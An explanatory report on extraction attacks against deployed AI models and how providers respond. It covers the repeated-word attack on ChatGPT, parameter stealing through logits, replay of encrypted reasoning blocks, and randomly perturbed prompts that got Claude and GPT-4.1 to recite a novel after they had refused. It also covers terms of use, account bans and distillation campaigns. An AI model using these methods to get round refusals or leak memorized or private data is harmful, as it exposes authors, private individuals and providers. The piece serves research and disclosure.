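# Disclosing extraction attacks on deployed AI models: how providers respond with rules, filters and fixes, and what this means for researchers

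## What is an extraction attack, and what does it mean to disclose one?

An extraction attack is a way of querying a deployed AI model so that it reveals training data, parameters or hidden reasoning that its provider meant to withhold. The attacker needs only ordinary customer access. Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2020, usually after telling the companies concerned. The companies have responded with contract terms, account bans, filters, changes to their products and, rarely, changes to the models themselves.

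### How a chat model is made and reached

A chat model begins as a text predictor. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. OpenAI (2023), the company that makes ChatGPT, describes using trillions of words and months on a supercomputer to train a single model. The model receives text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It consists of parameters, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the correct next word more likely. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If someone types "write a story about a princess", the GPT-4 base model usually continues the sentence, perhaps with "who loves horses", instead of writing a story.

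Alignment training, which OpenAI calls post-training, turns the base model into a polite assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. The model learns to follow instructions, stay in a conversational format and refuse some requests. This stage uses small, carefully made datasets to adjust the parameters that pretraining produced, so information stored in them during pretraining may remain.

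A model's parameters can hold enough information to regenerate some passages of its training data word for word, or nearly so. Researchers call this memorization. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", which is right in the sense that no folder of web pages sits inside the model. But the same page describes removing duplicates from the training data to reduce the risk of repeating it, which suggests that models can repeat some of it.

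Outsiders can use the finished model by typing into a chat window or by writing programs that send queries through an API, an interface that developers pay for by use. The API often gives finer control than the chat window, and some APIs have returned not only text but also the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens.

### What the attacks take, and from whom

Training data was the earliest of the three targets. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that recovers individual training examples by querying the model. The attack extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document.

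Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define a training passage *x* as extractably memorized if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt *p* that makes the model output *x*, or Gen(*p*) = *x*. In practice, they counted a success when at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. By contrast, a passage is discoverably memorized if a tester who already has it can give the model its true beginning and get the rest. Even a very long attack extracts only part of what a model has memorized. When the researchers generated several hundred billion tokens with the open model GPT-Neo 6B, they extracted only about 35% of the passages they knew to be discoverably memorized.

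Some of the people harmed may never have used the product. When Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, its output included personal details of dozens of people, including an email signature with its owner's contact information. Book authors object to models reproducing their work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract eleven in-copyright books from four commercial models. Most attempts yielded a tenth of the book or less, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word.

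Results like that one can end up in court. In two American copyright cases, the judges found that training a model can be fair use, and noted that the plaintiffs had presented no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that both the extracted text and its memorized form inside the model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Providers therefore have a legal as well as a reputational stake in what extraction researchers find.

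When an attack extracts a model's parameters, the loss falls on the provider itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix **W** to get one score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. Since *h* is much smaller than *l* (in the LLaMA models, *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192 and *l* is 32,000), all the possible score lists lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can therefore find *h*, the width of the model, by counting how many are linearly independent. The attacker can also recover **W** from these lists, up to a linear transformation. No commercial API returned complete score lists, so the researchers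 first had to rebuild them from the few probabilities it did return.

One layer is a small part of a model, but providers keep even a model's width secret, partly to protect an expensive product from competitors and partly because knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack.

Hidden reasoning is the newest target. Many current models generate long step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and providers withhold or summarize it, mainly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the provider's outputs. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still sent the full reasoning to customers in an encrypted block, which the customer's software returned with the next request, so that the providers didn't have to store it. These blocks also worked in other sessions,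 in other people's accounts and, in many combinations, with other models from the same company. The researchers could therefore give a strong model's block to a weaker, less guarded model and get it to write out the contents.

That harms the provider by leaking its methods, but it also harmed customers. Developers often post logs of their sessions online with the encrypted blocks included. Panfilov and colleagues decoded the blocks in 6,708 public sessions and found at least one real sensitive item in 328 of them. Sessions from genuine users contained 62 API keys (codes that give access to a paid account) and 33 passwords. Of the 704 private items from these users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so a user could have removed every private item they saw in the log and still published those 64.

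Researchers use the term more loosely than this. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also covers attacks that copy a model's general behaviour and attacks that reconstruct the private instructions a company wrote for its application. Researchers also differ on how exact a copy must be. Nasr and colleagues accept only verbatim matches, while Ahmed and colleagues also count long, nearly verbatim spans.

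### A flaw and the ways of using it

In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system that makes attacks possible, and an exploit is one particular way of using that flaw. For example, suppose a website looks up its users by inserting whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. The vulnerability is that the visitor's text can be run as an instruction instead of being treated as a name. An exploit is a specific input that uses this flaw, such as a piece of database code containing the words "drop table", which can delete the entire list of users.

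The site's owner could put a firewall in front of the database and discard every request that contains "drop table". This is an exploit patch. It is quick and it blocks that string, but the code behind the firewall is still vulnerable, and a visitor who finds a different harmful command will get through. The owner could instead rewrite the code so that the database receives the command and the visitor's text separately and never runs the text. This is a root fix, because it stops every malicious string, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

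For training data, the flaw is that the model has memorized passages and can be made to output them, and each prompt that does this is an exploit. The best-known exploit is the repeated-word attack of 2023, in which ChatGPT was asked to repeat a word forever and eventually began to output its training data instead. Blocking such prompts does not remove the memorized passages from the model.

Training data extraction is harder to fix than a website flaw that exposes a database. The website's owner knows which line of code to rewrite and loses nothing by rewriting it, but nobody can point to the corresponding line in a language model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* also describes a trade-off in which performance often improves as models memorize more. Fixing the problem at its root may therefore reduce the model's quality as well as cost money.

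The other two targets are more like the database. Encrypted reasoning leaked because of a design decision about where to store it. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a random identifier. The customer would then have nothing to decode. This would fix the root cause of the replay of encrypted blocks without changing the model.

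### Six places where a provider can respond

A provider that learns of an attack can make a rule, act against an account, install a filter, change the API, retrain the model or change the training data. These responses are listed from shallowest to deepest, and the deeper ones generally take longer and cost more. How deep the response needs to be depends on where the flaw is.

A rule is a clause in the terms of use, the contract between provider and user, that forbids the attack. It changes nothing in the system, so it stops researchers who obey the terms but not thieves who ignore them. For example, *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), a study of how reasoning can be drawn out of models, tested extraction only on models that anyone can download, because the major providers' terms restrict automated extraction from their commercial models.

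Suspending or banning an account stops an identified attacker only while that attacker has no other account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, some of them designed to make the models write out the reasoning behind an answer. The attribution is Anthropic's own. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. A doctoral student with a single account in her own name has no others to switch to, so bans too most affect the people who are easiest to find.

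Filters are the first response on the list to act on the attack itself. A prompt filter catches only prompts that resemble a known exploit. An output filter is more robust in principle because it does not depend on the prompt's wording, but the provider must know which text to look for, and the filter may miss a slightly altered copy. Both kinds of filter sit outside the model, so they do not block attacks that reach the same model by a route that bypasses them.

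A provider can change its API to remove the information or control that an attack depends on. The change applies to every user, so honest developers may lose a useful feature. After Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported their attack on parameters, OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. The API must still return something useful, though, and that may be enough for an attacker. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the summaries that providers publish in place of hidden reasoning reveal enough for another model to learn from. An API change also does little to stop the extraction of memorized training data, because that data appears in the text of the answer.

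Retraining usually means more alignment training, intended to make the model decline to recite memorized text. OpenAI (2025) lists such training among its privacy measures. The book experiments give some idea of how much harder it makes attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both refused a plain request to continue *Harry Potter*, so Ahmed and colleagues resubmitted the request with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order. Claude complied after 258 versions and then produced almost the whole book. GPT-4.1 complied after 5,179, but refused again at the end of the first chapter. Other safeguards may have contributed to those refusals, but the passages were still in both models' parameters. Training a model to refuse only hides memorized text, so retraining would count as a root fix only if it removed that text.

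Providers can try to prevent extraction by changing the training data, because no prompt can extract a passage that the model never saw. OpenAI says that it excludes sites that mainly aggregate personal data, removes duplicates and masks personal details before training. A model already in use has learned from the old data, so cleaner data helps only once the provider has pretrained a new model. Partial cleaning also gives only partial protection. Nasr and colleagues found that heavily duplicated passages are easier to extract, which suggests that removing duplicates should help. Yet when they compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, copied training text made up 0.60% of the output of the version trained without duplicates and 0.55% of the output of the version trained with them. Cleaner training data does not prevent the extraction of parameters or hidden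 reasoning.

### Telling the provider

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the provider privately, then publishes after an agreed or announced period, often 90 days. This gives the provider time to act and a reason to do so before publication.

Disclosing an attack doesn't guarantee that the provider will fix it. Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended. The outcome seemed better for Panfilov and colleagues, whose attacks stopped working after the providers acknowledged their report. But researchers who see only the API may be unable to tell whether a provider has redesigned its encryption (a root fix) or only blocked one kind of request (an exploit patch), because the failed attack looks much the same in both cases.

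AI companies also use the phrase for reporting bugs that their models find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) are both about that. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 such bugs to 680 open-source projects, which to its knowledge had patched 629 of them. In those cases the AI company finds the bug and someone else has to fix it. With an extraction attack, the flaw is in the company's own product, and Anthropic handles reports from outside researchers under a separate policy.

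## What happened after ChatGPT was asked to repeat a word forever?

Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind discovered the repeated-word attack by accident. On July 11, 2023, while working on attacks for an unrelated paper, he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt contained something like "and then say poem poem poem". He and his colleagues did not understand what they had found until July 31, when they compared some of the odd output with The Pile, a public collection of training text they had used before, and found long passages that appeared in both.

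*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that several independent researchers also discovered the trick in early August, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they didn't realize that the model was outputting its training data. The prompt was therefore already public when the team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30, but it was still a secret that the output contained training data.

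The researchers discussed the details with OpenAI and published on November 28, after the usual 90-day disclosure period. They also sent early drafts to the developers of the open models in their study.

### How the attack works

When researchers asked ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it wrote the word several hundred times, then produced unrelated text. The researchers called this divergence. Most of the unrelated text was nonsense, but a small part came word for word from the training data. The prompt didn't need to say "forever", because the model often diverged after fewer than 200 repeats.

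The attack works only with words that are a single token. The researchers measured this on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that continues text instead of chatting and gave them the probability of each token. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. Some one-token words also worked far better than others. The word "company" made ChatGPT recite training data 164 times as often as "know".

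Nobody has fully explained why this happens, but the researchers suspect that it stems from how developers prepare training text. During pretraining, developers join many documents together with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. OpenAI doesn't let customers type that marker, but a long run of one token may have a similar effect. The researchers tested this idea on LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. As the repeats increased, the model's internal response to the repeated token came to resemble its response to the marker that opens a document. Random text did not have this effect.

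This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not look inside ChatGPT. It also explains only why a model abandons the task, and LLaMA 7B abandoned the task without reciting anything. To recite, a model must also have memorized a lot of text. The researchers speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same text many times over. Such training can make a model that is cheap to run perform well, but it also increases memorization.

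Later experiments support the view that divergence and recitation are separate problems. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2023 paper, reports tests of repetitive prompts on twelve open models. All of them diverged, but the larger Pythia model and LLaMA 65B almost never went on to recite training data (in under 0.05% and 0.14% of cases). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, which together cost $113 and yielded text from 23 training documents. The attack did not work on GPT-4.

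### How the researchers knew that the text was memorized

A language model can invent a convincing news story or email signature, so the researchers had to show that ChatGPT was copying its training data. They couldn't compare its output with that data directly because OpenAI keeps it secret. In the earlier work on GPT-2, researchers had searched Google by hand for each suspicious passage, but that was too slow for the amount of text the team now had.

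The researchers built a substitute for ChatGPT's secret training data by combining four of the largest public collections of training text (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into about nine terabytes, mostly web text. They counted a passage of ChatGPT's output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row, or roughly 38 words, appeared verbatim in this collection.

To search that much text quickly, they used an index called a suffix array, which lists every ending of a text in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string in the text begins at least one of these endings, as "nan" begins "nana". A computer can therefore find the string by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a name in a phone book. The team split the 45-terabyte index for the whole collection into 32 parts. One large machine took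 three weeks to build the index and run every search in the study.

Two writers can produce the same short phrase by chance, so the researchers also had to justify the threshold of 50 tokens. They looked for overlaps between RedPajama and news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. They also discarded matches that consisted of repeated spaces or lists of numbers.

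A match proves only that the passage was on the web before ChatGPT produced it. The inference that OpenAI trained on it is still very strong, because ChatGPT produced a real bitcoin address and working web addresses containing long random codes, which no model could produce by chance. In *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, an article from the week of publication, a 404 Media reporter independently searched for passages that the researchers had published and found them on CNN, Goodreads, fan wikis and other sites.

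The method is much more likely to miss memorized text than to count invented text as memorized. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 online, while the index had matched only 70. Both methods can confirm only publicly available text. If ChatGPT had recited a private or licensed document, the researchers would have had no way to recognize it, though such a leak could do more harm.

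### What the attack recovered

The researchers spent about $200 on queries and extracted several megabytes of text containing more than 10,000 unique memorized passages. The 2025 paper gives the exact count as 27,171. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was longer than 4,000. ChatGPT also output paragraphs from novels, all of Poe's *The Raven*, computer code and the abstract of a *Nature* paper.

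Over 93% of the passages appeared only once, so the attack was far from running out of new ones. The total is hard to estimate. The researchers first used the Good-Turing estimator, which uses the number of items seen only once to judge how likely the next item is to be new. It gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. But when they tried the same method on GPT-Neo 6B, it underestimated the total until they had extracted about 500 million examples, and their sample from ChatGPT was more than a thousand times smaller. If ChatGPT's output of new passages declined in the same way as GPT-Neo's, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte, though nobody has extracted that much from ChatGPT.

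The researchers searched 15,000 outputs of the attack for phone and fax numbers, email and postal addresses, social media handles, web addresses, names and birthdays, and checked what they found against the index. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized personal information. The 2025 paper gives a lower figure, 9.5%, but it counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which the researchers found with automated tools that they describe as imperfect. Both figures are shares of what ChatGPT produced under attack, so they don't measure how often normal conversations reveal personal information.

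In the attack's strongest setting, over 5% of ChatGPT's output consisted of direct copies of training data at least 50 tokens long. The researchers also report that the attack made ChatGPT reproduce training data about 150 times as often as it otherwise did.

### Why ordinary testing missed it

Together, those two numbers show how a company could test a model carefully and still miss the problem. Suppose that 5% of outputs under attack contain copied text and that the rate in normal use is 150 times lower, or about 0.033%. A tester who examines 1,000 ordinary outputs would have about a 72% chance of finding no copied text, since (1 − 0.00033)^1000 ≈ 0.72. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one copied passage, the tester would need about 9,000 ordinary outputs, but only 59 outputs produced with the attack.

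The arithmetic is right, but it makes the rates look more comparable than they are:

- **Tokens and outputs.** The researchers measured the share of *tokens* that belonged to copied passages, while the illustration needs the share of *outputs* that contain one. In a small test for the 2025 paper, 0.08% of the tokens from ordinary GPT-3.5 were copied, but 0.29% of its outputs contained a copied passage. At that rate, 1,000 outputs would yield about three hits, and the chance of finding none would be only about 5%.
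- **Best case and average.** The 5% comes from the strongest setting, but the factor of 150 doesn't. The measured rate without the attack was 0.02% of tokens, and 150 times that is 3%.
- **Normal use.** The 0.02% does not come from normal use. The researchers got it with an older attack, in which they gave the model random snippets of Wikipedia and asked it to continue. The paper's abstract describes this baseline as ChatGPT "behaving properly", while the caption of its first chart refers to "prior attacks". Nobody measured how often ChatGPT recites training data to someone who wants a recipe.

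The 72% therefore shows how a small sample can miss a rare event, and is not an estimate of what OpenAI's testers would have found. They might well have seen a few copied passages, but so few would have been reassuring. At 0.02%, ChatGPT seemed to leak less than any open model in the study, the lowest of which was OPT 1.3B at 0.031%. Further ordinary testing would only have measured that low rate more precisely.

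A test for discoverable memorization, which prompts a model with the true beginning of a passage, would also have failed. Training ChatGPT to chat had kept such a test from detecting the memorized text, but had not removed it. The researchers tried the test with the 1,000 longest memorized passages they had extracted from ChatGPT. ChatGPT completed the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in 75%.

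That result best supports the researchers' main recommendation that companies test the base model as well as the finished assistant. A poor result on the base model would show the company how much text there was to extract, though it wouldn't prove that customers could extract it. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI never released the base model behind ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI did

The attack seems to have stopped working by the time the public heard about it. A 404 Media reporter tried it for an article on the paper's publication, but it failed, and a summary of the exchange read "'Repeating 'poem' request denied'". According to the article, OpenAI had patched the flaw after the researchers reported it. The researchers wrote that they believed it was "now safe" to publish, and thanked OpenAI for its "collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability".

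A second article suggests a later date. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported in December 2023 that ChatGPT was "now" flagging such requests as violations of its terms of service and content policy. Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI acted only after the paper came out.

Both accounts can be true if OpenAI acted twice, first by making the model or a filter refuse the request and then by adding a visible warning. One reporter's single failed attempt is weak evidence for the first step, because ChatGPT had sometimes refused to repeat words even during the original experiments, on the grounds that "it would not be productive". The researchers' remarks are better evidence that OpenAI did something before November 28, but they don't describe what it did.

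The surviving versions of OpenAI's contracts suggest that it did not add a rule against the technique, although 404 Media's subheading said OpenAI had "banned" it. Press reports at the time also noted that OpenAI's policy did not mention endless repetition. OpenAI has separate contracts for individual ChatGPT users and for API customers, and the researchers used the API. The August edition of the API contract, *Business terms* (2023), dates from August 28, two days before the researchers sent their draft, so it can't have been a response to the draft.

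On November 14, two weeks before publication, OpenAI already had the draft when it updated both the API contract, in the next edition of its *Business terms* (2023), and the terms for individual users. Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online contracts, Bai (2023) reported in *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* that the individual terms now forbade users to circumvent OpenAI's security measures. Bai's summary does not mention repetition. The timing is the only evidence connecting the new clause to the draft, and OpenAI made several unrelated changes on the same day.

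OpenAI could still have added a specific rule after the December warning, but if it did, the rule was gone from its terms by December 2024. The list of forbidden acts in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), from that month, doesn't mention repeating words. Most likely, OpenAI based the warning on general clauses and wrote no new rule for this attack. These contracts don't show whether OpenAI briefly changed its separate content policy.

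It is also unclear which clause the warning rested on. Three items in the 2024 list could apply:

- **Reverse engineering.** Users may not try to discover the "underlying components" of the service, including its models. OpenAI had a version of this rule well before the attack: in its terms of March 14, 2023, OpenAI (2023) already forbade customers to decompile the service. But it is debatable whether a passage from somebody's website counts as a component of a model.
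- **Automated extraction.** Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". This describes a script that sends thousands of queries much better than it describes a curious person who types the prompt once, and that person would get the warning too.
- **Circumvention.** Users may not bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". This fits best, since the attack works by getting the model to abandon its alignment training. It would also cover anyone who rewords the prompt to get past a filter.

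OpenAI did not immediately respond when 404 Media asked for comment on the paper, and none of these accounts includes a public explanation from the company. Members of the public who tried the same prompt got a warning, but OpenAI kept working with the team that discovered the attack and helped with its next experiments. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for free credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples.

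The same paper states that OpenAI has patched this attack but that the general problem of divergence remains. It doesn't specify whether the patch was a filter, further training or both, and OpenAI has not said whether it removed any memorized text from the model. Engineers at Dropbox later tested which prompts the filter would block.

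## What do providers' rules forbid, and how are they enforced?

OpenAI most likely based its warning about repeated words on existing general clauses. Other providers have similar clauses, most of them broad enough to cover the queries that extraction research needs, whatever the researcher intends.

### What the documents forbid

Customers who accept a provider's terms of use also agree to its usage policies, which list forbidden conduct. OpenAI's current terms for individual users date from January 1, 2026, and its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, a month after the company announced them. Anthropic's equivalents are its Consumer Terms and Usage Policy, compared here in their 2025 editions. Google has general Terms of Service (May 2024), a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) and additional terms for programmers who use its Gemini models. Midjourney, which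 makes an image generator, rewrote its Terms of Service in December 2023, during a dispute described below. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording of the older ones may have changed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reverse engineering** | Users may not try to discover "underlying components", including models | Forbidden, except where the law protects it | Forbidden if it aims at trade secrets or other proprietary information; API customers may not extract the underlying data or models | Forbidden for both the service and its images |
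| **Automated data extraction** | Forbidden to individual users; business customers may extract data only as the API permits | No scraping; scripts need an API key or permission | No automated access that ignores a site's machine-readable instructions | No automated tools |
| **Getting round safeguards** | Forbidden | Forbidden without authorization if the aim is harmful output | No jailbreaking or adversarial prompting | No separate clause needed: Midjourney may ban anyone for any reason |
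| **Distillation and competing models** | No use of outputs to train substitutes for OpenAI's models | No competing products; no training on outputs without authorization | No use of outputs to develop machine learning models | No "competitive research" |
| **Security research** | No "unsolicited safety testing"; case-by-case exceptions | Possible with prior authorization | Exempt within Google's own testing programs; other exceptions at its discretion | No exception |

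The differences matter most for training data. Google's terms for API customers explicitly mention underlying data, so they cover the extraction of memorized text much more clearly than OpenAI's clause on "underlying components". Anthropic's rule on safeguards depends on the user's purpose, so a researcher who gets Claude to recite a novel could argue that the novel isn't a harmful output. OpenAI's users can't make that argument, because its ban on "circumventing our safeguards" applies whatever the purpose.

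The rules on automation depend on which product the researcher uses. A script that sends thousands of queries through the ChatGPT website breaks the terms for individuals. OpenAI's business terms forbid extracting data "other than as permitted through the APIs", and APIs are designed for scripted queries. Nasr and colleagues used the API for the repeated-word attack, so automation alone would not have put them in breach. The ban on reverse engineering also applies to business customers under OpenAI's services agreement of June 2025.

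The ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the hardest to interpret. It appears without a definition in a list of banned uses that also includes weapons development and gambling. Read literally, it covers any safety test that OpenAI did not ask for, however careful the tester. Yet the same document allows customers to use the models for research, "model evaluation and benchmarking". OpenAI may mean to let people measure how well a model performs but not test whether its safeguards hold. A test for memorized personal data does both, so a researcher would have to guess which clause applies. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* already contained the ban, so it is not a reaction to the events of 2026.

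In October 2026, OpenAI added a section on training other models to its rules. Customers must not try to extract "protected reasoning", OpenAI's name for hidden reasoning, through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumventing safeguards. Because the rule covers attempts, a failed experiment also breaks it.

The same section forbids using OpenAI's models to supply training data, scores, rankings or corrections for a substitute model, even if the customer doesn't train that model. It also applies when somebody later uses outputs from an evaluation for such training. That could worry a researcher who wants to publish a dataset of model outputs so that others can check her results, because the wording doesn't settle whether she would be responsible if a competitor trained on it.

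### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

Enforcement usually begins with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violence, but much of the process applies to other violations too. Automated systems examine what users type and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "suspicious"), blocklists of forbidden terms, and tools that compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. OpenAI also looks for patterns across several conversations, because a message can seem harmless on its own.

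The mildest response is a refusal, in which the model declines the request or a filter blocks it before the model answers. The user may hear nothing more.

A warning comes next. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common causes, including trying to bypass safety filters, exploiting vulnerabilities to generate forbidden content, and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns". An extraction experiment could easily involve all three. The help page describes a warning as "not an immediate suspension", but continued violations can lead to account restrictions or permanent deactivation.

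People may review a case before a ban. In cases of possible violence, trained staff read the flagged conversation and its context, because software can detect a signal without determining the user's intent. It is unclear how much human review an account flagged for extraction receives. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week to combat distillation. If the company were right about 99.9% of those accounts, it would still wrongly punish ten of every 10,000.

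OpenAI's terms let it suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules or could harm the company or anyone else. European customers have somewhat more protection. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require it to act "reasonably and objectively" and to make reasonable efforts to give notice before closing an account, so that the customer can save their data. OpenAI can skip the notice if it reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage. After a ban, it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

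An OpenAI user can appeal through a link in the warning email or an online form, and explain the context of the flagged activity. OpenAI promises to review these appeals, but it is judging the fairness of its own penalties. A researcher who did break a rule has a weak appeal, since the form is for people who believe OpenAI made a mistake.

Identity checks make a ban harder to evade. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its more advanced models through the API. In early 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because these were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest outside researchers are likely to use the same routes.

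### The o1 warnings

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models with long hidden reasoning, on September 12, 2024. ChatGPT showed a filtered version of the reasoning. Users immediately tried to get the original, and within days OpenAI emailed some of them.

PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* reproduced part of the email, which told users to make sure they were following the terms and usage policies. It warned that after further violations they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", meaning the new models. One user reported that the words "reasoning trace" were enough to trigger a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning inside the chat after telling the model *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace.

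OpenAI's system warned Goodside even though he had asked the model not to reveal its secret, which suggests that the phrase triggered the warning regardless of what he was asking for. One prompt can't prove that OpenAI used a simple blocklist, since a poorly tuned classifier could make the same mistake.

Marco Figueroa, by contrast, really was testing the safeguards. He managed Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, which pays people for finding flaws in AI models. As Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica in September 2024, Figueroa posted that he had received the email after "all my jailbreaks", and joked that he was now on a list of people to be banned. He complained that the warning interfered with his safety research. Even a perfectly accurate filter would have flagged his deliberate attempts to get past OpenAI's restrictions, unless OpenAI knew who he was and had decided to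 allow them.

When OpenAI released the models, it had published its reasons for hiding their reasoning. PC Gamer quoted the summary, in which the company cited "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explained the monitoring. The company hoped to read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning itself to be polite or to comply with policy. But reasoning without such training might contain things that OpenAI did not want customers to see, so the company decided to hide it from everyone but itself.

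The monitoring argument is a serious reason not to display the reasoning by default. If customers could read all of it, OpenAI would be under pressure to clean up the text, which would make it less useful as evidence of what a model was doing. The argument is a weaker reason to threaten the few people who extract some of the reasoning, since their experiments don't force OpenAI to retrain anything. The commercial argument applies more directly to them, because leaked reasoning can help a competitor train its own model even if only a few people obtain it.

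### Midjourney and Reid Southen

In December 2023, Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on Hollywood films, began posting images from Midjourney that closely resembled frames from well-known films. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which IEEE Spectrum published in January 2024, Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed many of these images beside the originals. Some prompts named a film, but others did not. Even the single word "screencap" could produce recognizable film characters.

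These experiments were extraction attacks on an image model. Anyone who had seen the film could check Southen's results by comparing the two pictures, so he did not need a nine-terabyte index.

According to Southen and Marcus, Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, then banned his second account after he posted more images. Just before Christmas, the company apparently changed its terms to forbid using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", with legal action or a permanent ban as possible penalties. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost access to both. Midjourney did not refund his subscriptions.

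This is Southen's own account of his dispute, and he and Marcus inferred the company's motive from the timing. Midjourney released a new version of its model in the same week, so it may have been updating its terms anyway. The new clause can't have been the basis for the first two bans, because they came before it, but Midjourney's terms already allowed it to ban people for any reason.

Whether a user breaks this clause depends on what they are trying to do, so it fits Southen's experiments poorly. Someone who types "screencap" has not asked for a particular film, and someone who requests a still to document copying is trying to expose an infringement. But Midjourney decides who has broken the rule. Banning Southen did not stop other customers from getting the same pictures, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over images of their characters.

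### Why providers want strict rules

The providers' best argument concerns people who extract far more than Southen or Figueroa did. In February 2026, Anthropic described campaigns in which it attributed over 13 million exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

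DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its prompts were especially relevant to hidden reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. A curious user of o1 might have typed a similar prompt. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

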